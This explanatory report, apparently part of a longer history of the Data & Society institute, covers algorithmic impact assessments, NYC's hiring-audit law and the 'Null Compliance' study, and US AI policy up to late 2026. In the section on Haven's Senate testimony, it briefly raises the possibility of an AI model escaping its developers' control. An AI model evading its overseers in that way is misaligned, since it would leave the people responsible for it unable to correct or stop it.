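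Elish and Watkins then joined three colleagues to study how to hold the owners of such systems accountable for their effects. An algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) is a structured study of whom an automated system may affect and how, ideally completed before the system is used. In *Assembling Accountability*, Moss, Watkins and colleagues (2021) looked for lessons for AIAs in five older kinds of assessment, covering city budgets, the environment, human rights, data protection and privacy. They found the same ten components in all five.

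Their environmental example shows what each component does. In 2014, Anadarko Petroleum wanted to drill dozens of gas wells on federal land in Wyoming.

| Component | What it settles | The Wyoming wells |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of legitimacy | Which law or norm supports the assessment | The National Environmental Policy Act |
| Actors and forum | Who must answer, and to whom | Anadarko answers to the Bureau of Land Management |
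| Catalyzing event | What sets it off | A plan to build on federal land |
| Time frame | When it takes place | Before the bureau decides on a permit |
| Public access | Who can read it | Everyone, because the bureau publishes it |
| Public consultation | Who has a say | Anyone may comment during a set period |
| Method | How assessors predict the effects | Field surveys, and comparisons with a smaller project and with no project |
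| Assessors | Who does the work | Consultants whom Anadarko hired |
| Impacts | What they measure | Changes to air, soil, water, wildlife and historic objects, graded by severity |
| Harms and redress | What damage may follow, and what anyone can do about it | Pollution or lost habitat, with steps to limit the damage |

Anadarko paid its own assessors, but the bureau could question their work and refuse the permit. Moss and colleagues therefore consider the forum most important, meaning the body to which a company must explain itself and which can impose consequences. They don't count it as accountability when a company audits its own software and decides for itself what to do about the results, however careful the audit is.

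They also distinguish an impact from a harm. A harm is something bad that a person goes through, and an impact is a measurement that stands in for it. If hiring software makes more mistakes about women than about men, the difference in error rates is an impact, and the harm is that a woman unfairly misses out on a job. The company could make the error rates equal and still reject qualified people of both sexes for something like a gap in their employment. Someone who only compared the two rates would miss this harm.

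Software can also do harm when it makes no mistakes. Face recognition that misidentifies people has led to wrongful arrests, and an accuracy test can detect those errors. But a system that recognized everyone correctly would get a perfect score on that test and could still frighten people away from a protest.

Facebook's assessment of its role in Myanmar is their most serious example. Over half a million Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, had fled to Bangladesh from violence in which Facebook was accused of playing a part. In 2018 the company hired the consulting firm Business for Social Responsibility, which interviewed about 60 potentially affected people and other stakeholders in Myanmar. The consultants reported effects on rights such as security, privacy and freedom of expression, but they never used the word "refugee" or directly acknowledged the genocide.

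The consultants warned that people could use Facebook to spread hatred and incite violence, but their categories left out the particular harm to people who had lost their homes, and therefore the question of what Facebook might owe them. No outside body could make the company answer that question, and Facebook was free to choose which recommendations to follow.

Moss and colleagues conclude that assessors should first identify the harms, with help from the people who may suffer them, and then decide what to measure. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, likewise urge researchers to keep impacts as close as possible to actual harms. This approach will miss some harms, because assessors can't measure a harm nobody has thought of, and some of the people most at risk may not know an assessment is going on.

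Moss and colleagues don't recommend one arrangement of the ten components. They point out that environmental assessment took shape over decades of lawsuits, research and public argument, and they expect AIAs to need a similar process. That is a reasonable reading of the history, but it gives little guidance to a legislator who has to write a bill now. They do warn against a law that orders companies to assess their systems but lets them choose how, because companies can satisfy it with a checklist.

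## Influence on AI policy and on researchers' careers, up to 2026

When Moss and colleagues published their advice on impact assessments in 2021, a new administration in Washington was starting to write AI policy, and several people close to Data & Society worked for it. It is hard to establish how much the institute changed that policy, because the evidence varies in strength. A seat on a committee shows that officials were willing to listen. A citation, or an author who worked on both a paper and a policy, shows how an idea could have passed from research into policy. A changed rule or practice is the best evidence, though someone else may have caused the change.

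### The White House and the Blueprint

In her interview with Doyuran, boyd says that two of her co-authors on the fairness traps paper later worked on AI policy at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. She doesn't name them, but they are the computer scientists Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Sorelle Friedler. Both worked on the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which the office published in October 2022. Alondra Nelson, who had sat on Data & Society's board, led the project.

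The Blueprint lists five things people should expect from automated systems: safety and effectiveness, protection from discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and a human who can reconsider a decision. It recommends that developers consult the communities a system will affect and publish an algorithmic impact assessment where possible.

This fits the traps paper, which told designers to think about the people around the software, as a developer who has to provide a human alternative must do. But civil rights groups had wanted similar protections since 2014, and the White House consulted widely. Venkatasubramanian and Friedler were established researchers on fairness before they wrote the paper with boyd, and might well have gone to Washington without it. The paper's ideas could have reached the Blueprint through the shared authors, but that doesn't show that the Blueprint would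 have been different without the institute.

The Blueprint was also voluntary. The first recommendation in Data & Society's *Response to the White House OSTP Request for Information on National Priorities* (2023) was to put the Blueprint into practice across federal agencies. The institute also asked the government to ban AI where the harms were too great and to limit job losses. In March 2024 the White House budget office ordered agencies to complete an impact assessment before using AI that could affect people's rights or safety.

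That order is the clearest example of a federal rule changing in the direction the institute wanted. But it is weak evidence of the institute's influence, because many other groups had wanted the same thing, and President Biden had issued an executive order the previous October telling the budget office to write such rules.

### Haven's seats, and advice about expertise

Janet Haven, the institute's executive director, had more direct access to officials than boyd did in these years. According to Data & Society's page *Janet Haven*, she served from 2022 to 2025 on the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which advises the executive branch, and chaired its working group on rights, trust and safety. In 2024 she also became an expert adviser to the members of a United Nations advisory body on AI, which, like the committee, could not make rules.

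In 2023 the Senate's leaders held a series of forums on AI, and Haven spoke at the one on "doomsday scenarios". In *Democrats Have A Mandate. They Can't Repeat Congress's Tech Governance Failures*, Haven (2026) recalls telling senators to govern the harms AI was already causing, arguing that this would build the "muscle" to guard against a catastrophic loss of control.

This argument has some merit. A regulator that could demand evidence from a maker of hiring software would have inspectors, legal powers and some experience using them, and it could apply all of these to a company building much more powerful systems. The tests would be less useful there, because comparing how often software selects men and women doesn't show whether a model could escape its developers' control. The argument also assumes that Congress would act soon enough for the experience to be useful.

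In 2024 Senator Chuck Schumer released an AI policy roadmap that, in Haven's description, essentially advised various committees to consider various concerns. Haven had taken part in prominent policy discussions, but Congress passed no law as a result.

The institute's advice to government agencies was largely about whom they should hire. In *AI Governance Needs Sociotechnical Expertise*, Oduro and Kneese (2024) argue that technical assessments alone can't govern AI, because a system's performance also depends on who designed it, who operates it and which organization uses it. They conclude that agencies need people trained in the humanities and social sciences. They support this by citing the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary federal guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

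NIST's framework describes AI systems as sociotechnical. Data & Society cites NIST, which shows that the two agree but not whether either influenced the other. Their shared use of the word doesn't settle the question, because researchers in London were already using it in the 1950s in studies of coal mining. An agency can also easily adopt the word without hiring any ethnographers. Data & Society's *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy* warns that the term, despite its growing popularity, may be among the most misunderstood in AI policy.

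People at the institute have also studied how research reaches policy. In *Troubling translation*, Oduro, Marwick and colleagues (2025) use two case studies to argue that the common advice to "translate" findings for officials overlooks how policy gets made, and that meaningful relationships with policymakers matter more. That is plausible, since an official who already trusts a researcher can ask a question while a rule is still in draft. But two cases can't show how often this works, and three of the four authors work for the institute, which invests heavily in such relationships.

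### What changed in 2025

Influence that depends on relationships with officials can end when those officials leave office. On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. In April his budget office replaced the 2024 AI rules for federal agencies. In July the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI risk framework. Data & Society had studied misinformation for years and was starting to study climate change.

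The reversal was partial. The new rules still require agencies to do an impact assessment for "high-impact" uses of AI, but they dropped the separate duties to look for unequal effects on different groups. Impact assessments may have survived partly because agencies can treat them as paperwork, the weakness Moss and colleagues had warned about.

The administration and its allies in Congress also tried to stop states from writing their own AI rules. *Fight Against Attempts to Block States from Regulating AI*, by the AI Now Institute, a research group Kate Crawford co-founded, describes repeated attempts during 2025, including a threat to put a limit on state AI laws into a defense spending bill. This was serious for Data & Society because states and cities had gone further than Congress in requiring companies to examine their software.

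### New York City's hiring law

One such rule, New York City's Local Law 144, took effect in July 2023. It requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year and post the results online. The audit tests whether a tool treats people differently by race or gender. Employers must also tell applicants that they use such a tool.

About five months later, 155 students posed as job seekers and searched 391 employers' websites for these documents. They found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. The students were working with researchers at Cornell University, Data & Society and Consumer Reports, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*.

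The study, *Null Compliance* (2024), explains why nobody can tell whether the other 373 employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. For example, a company needs an audit if it bases half of a candidate's score on the software, 30 percent on an interview and 20 percent on experience. If it instead gave the same software 30 percent of the weight and the interview 40 percent, it wouldn't need an audit, provided the software couldn't overrule the other factors.

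Each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered, and an applicant can't see the weights. An employer with no posted audit might not use such software, might have decided that the law doesn't apply, might be waiting for an auditor, or might have done the audit and kept the results private. Outsiders can therefore count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't, a situation the researchers call "null compliance."

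Employers also have a reason not to post their audits. If a tool advances 50 of every 100 men and 35 of every 100 women, the women's rate is 70 percent of the men's, below the regulators' 80 percent threshold. The city law lets the employer keep using the tool as long as it posts the figure, but the figure could help someone sue under federal law. Nearly all the posted audits reported ratios above 80 percent. That could mean most hiring tools pass, or that employers whose tools fail don't post.

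The city's penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year by the researchers' calculation. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had to wait for complaints, which applicants can hardly make if they don't know an employer is using the software. The researchers knew of no complaints.

The study can't show whether the law reduced discrimination, and the researchers think the law's design makes that impossible to find out. The study does support Moss and colleagues' claim that a strong outside forum is needed.

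In December 2025 New York State's comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, reached a similar conclusion. His auditors found that the department had trouble identifying violations, particularly when employers disclosed nothing, according to a summary that 100percentbronx (2025) reposted. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors called enforcement "ineffective" and warns employers to expect more enforcement. The agreement between the two investigations makes the study more credible, but it doesn't show that the study prompted the audit. Stricter enforcement was still only a prediction when DLA Piper wrote.

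### Trying out impact assessments

Data & Society opened its Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab in May 2023 to work out how to do the impact assessments it had been recommending. Several bills in Congress and state legislatures would have required them, but Jacob Metcalf, who led the institute's research on AI in practice, told Semafor that nobody knew how to do one. He said technology companies would "grade their own homework" without tested methods.

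Data & Society's *The Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab* (2024) describes the lab's pilots with governments, nonprofits and companies after about a year of work. The team first used a template to decide whether a partner was worth the risk, because a nonprofit's presence can make a harmful system look respectable. It then spent months getting to know the partner's staff and local community groups. Workshops brought community advocates together with auditors, social scientists and technology workers to discuss what the system might do to people. The team passed on what it had heard, but the partner made the decisions, and the lab doesn't certify that any system is safe.

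Almost every pilot took far longer than planned. In one, the product changed dramatically twenty minutes before the first workshop, and the team had to rearrange the workshop in a hurry. In others, the staff working with the team lost their jobs.

Residents changed the process. In one city, they wanted to learn about AI in workshops, not only evaluate a system for the city. Some communities asked why anyone needed AI for the task at all, a question that a checklist for assessing a particular product would probably omit. The team came to call its work "impact engagement" because so much of it was building relationships.

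It's less clear whether residents changed any software. Some partners told the team that its presence had let them say no, slow an assessment down, or argue for abandoning a system. Those would be real changes in practice, but the lab gives no names or outcomes, and the partners may have been generous to people they had worked with for months.

The pilots also show why participation is hard to scale. A company may sell the same system to hundreds of cities and want one assessment that covers them all, but a workshop in one city records what residents think about the system there. The company can repeat the process everywhere, which would take years, or generalize from a few places and risk the portability trap. The lab now offers a toolkit, described in Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab*, that lets others reuse its method. They can avoid designing the workshops themselves,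 but they still have to win participants' trust.

One partial answer, proposed by Young, Fox and colleagues (2025) in *Gear Shift*, is for a city to consult residents before it begins the process of buying technology, when they can still say that they would rather have something else. After the city has signed a contract, residents can mostly just suggest adjustments. Young and colleagues advise agencies to "just try", and recommend early announcements, including informal social media posts, and more openness about how agencies fund projects.

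### Where the people went

Many of the institute's early researchers now work elsewhere. Madeleine Clare Elish, who coined the term "moral crumple zone", went to Google to work on responsible AI, and Elizabeth Anne Watkins, her co-author on the hospital study, joined Intel's research labs. Andrew Selbst, lead author on the traps paper, became a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles. Rebecca Wexler, the fellow who wanted courts to see the source code of forensic software, joined the law faculty at Berkeley. Angèle Christin, who compared courts and newsrooms, went to Stanford, and Joan Donovan continued her research on media manipulation at Harvard and then Boston University.

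Friedler served in the White House and is a professor at Haverford College. Alice Marwick, who led the first media manipulation project, taught at the University of North Carolina and later returned to Data & Society as its director of research.

The institute can't take credit for all of this, because it chose people who were already doing well. Christin and Friedler, for example, were already researchers when they arrived. A fair test would compare the fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place. Without that comparison, the best evidence that the institute made a difference is Elish, who did her best-known work there, on a grant the institute had raised. Wexler is another good example, since she came straight from law school, and a year's support probably matters more at that stage.

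Elish's move gave someone with her ideas a position inside Google, comparable to Haven's seat on the advisory committee, but it does not show that Google changed.

boyd thinks these connections are what the institute did best. She told Doyuran that its strength was "not the publications we put out there, but the gatherings we hosted", and she considers the networks that grew out of them its legacy. The White House appointments fit that view, and so does the argument about relationships in *Troubling translation*. But networks are easy to credit with too much, since their members would have met some of the same people anyway, and few records show what a conversation led to. boyd also spent much of her time there bringing people together, so she saw that side of the institute up close. Her judgment may undervalue the publications, too. Much of what people could usefully discuss at a gathering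 came from someone's months of fieldwork.

### The institute and boyd in late 2026

boyd is now the Geri Gay Professor of Communication at Cornell. In Hendrix (2026), in *The 'Jenga Politics' Threatening the US Census*, she says she ran Data & Society for a decade, which must include the years after Haven took over.

boyd's book on the 2020 census, *Data Are Made, Not Found*, came out in September. She told Hendrix that it started with a question about AI. She had been advising the Census Bureau and wanted to get back to research, because she expected a battle over AI and wanted to understand what makes data legitimate. The head of the bureau pointed out that the census had been working on that problem for 230 years, and he agreed to let her attend any meeting she wanted.

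The book follows the civil servants who had to count each of 331,449,281 people once, in the right place, while politicians fought over the budget, schedule and statistical methods. Its title connects this work to AI. If census takers miss many people in a neighborhood, a program that uses the count to decide where a city needs clinics will underestimate the need there, however good the program is. boyd and Crawford made a similar point about Twitter in 2011, but the census is a harder case because its makers are trying to reach everyone.

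Data & Society hosted an online discussion of the book with Haven, but by then its work had moved closer to political advocacy. Its policy team wants to challenge "the coercive power of private and state actors", according to Data & Society's *Policy Engagement*, and works mainly with federal and state agencies, lawmakers, unions and advocacy groups. In October 2026 the Roosevelt Institute (2026), a progressive think tank, announced three residents in a joint program with Data & Society, who will study how public policy should shape investment in generative AI. This work is far from the ethnography that boyd says she founded Data & Society to support.

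After Democrats won control of Congress in November, the institute quickly published an agenda for the new members. *Pour une IA au service de l'intérêt public* (Guillaud, 2026) summarizes it. The institute wants Congress to require independent safety tests of the most advanced AI models, ban secrecy agreements over data centers and pass a general privacy law. Companies that run chatbots would have to tell users they are talking to an AI and detect when someone may be suicidal, and federal authorities could suspend a chatbot that causes serious harm. The agenda also covers online scams, money for public research and the right to strike.

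Haven's demand for safety tests is a change of emphasis. In 2023 she presented regulating present harms as preparation for catastrophic ones. In her article of November 23, 2026, she says that the minimum Congress should do now includes taking steps to prevent catastrophic risk as well as protecting people's rights. She worries most that the industry will use its money to persuade Democrats to accept weak rules, as she thinks it has done with both parties before.

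Haven reads the election as a mandate to control AI. Marwick (2026), in *A New Agenda for Tech Regulation Beyond AI*, agrees that voters wanted to curb the industry's power, but she also lists the cost of living, tariffs, the war on Iran and President Trump's unpopularity as factors. Winning candidates campaigned on data centers and AI, but the results alone can't show how many people voted for them for that reason.

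A more immediate obstacle is the presidential veto. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) points out that any bill has to get past a president who prefers light regulation, and he sees that as a chance to avoid heavy-handed rules. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so most of Data & Society's agenda would need substantial Republican support. The new Congress doesn't meet until January 2027.
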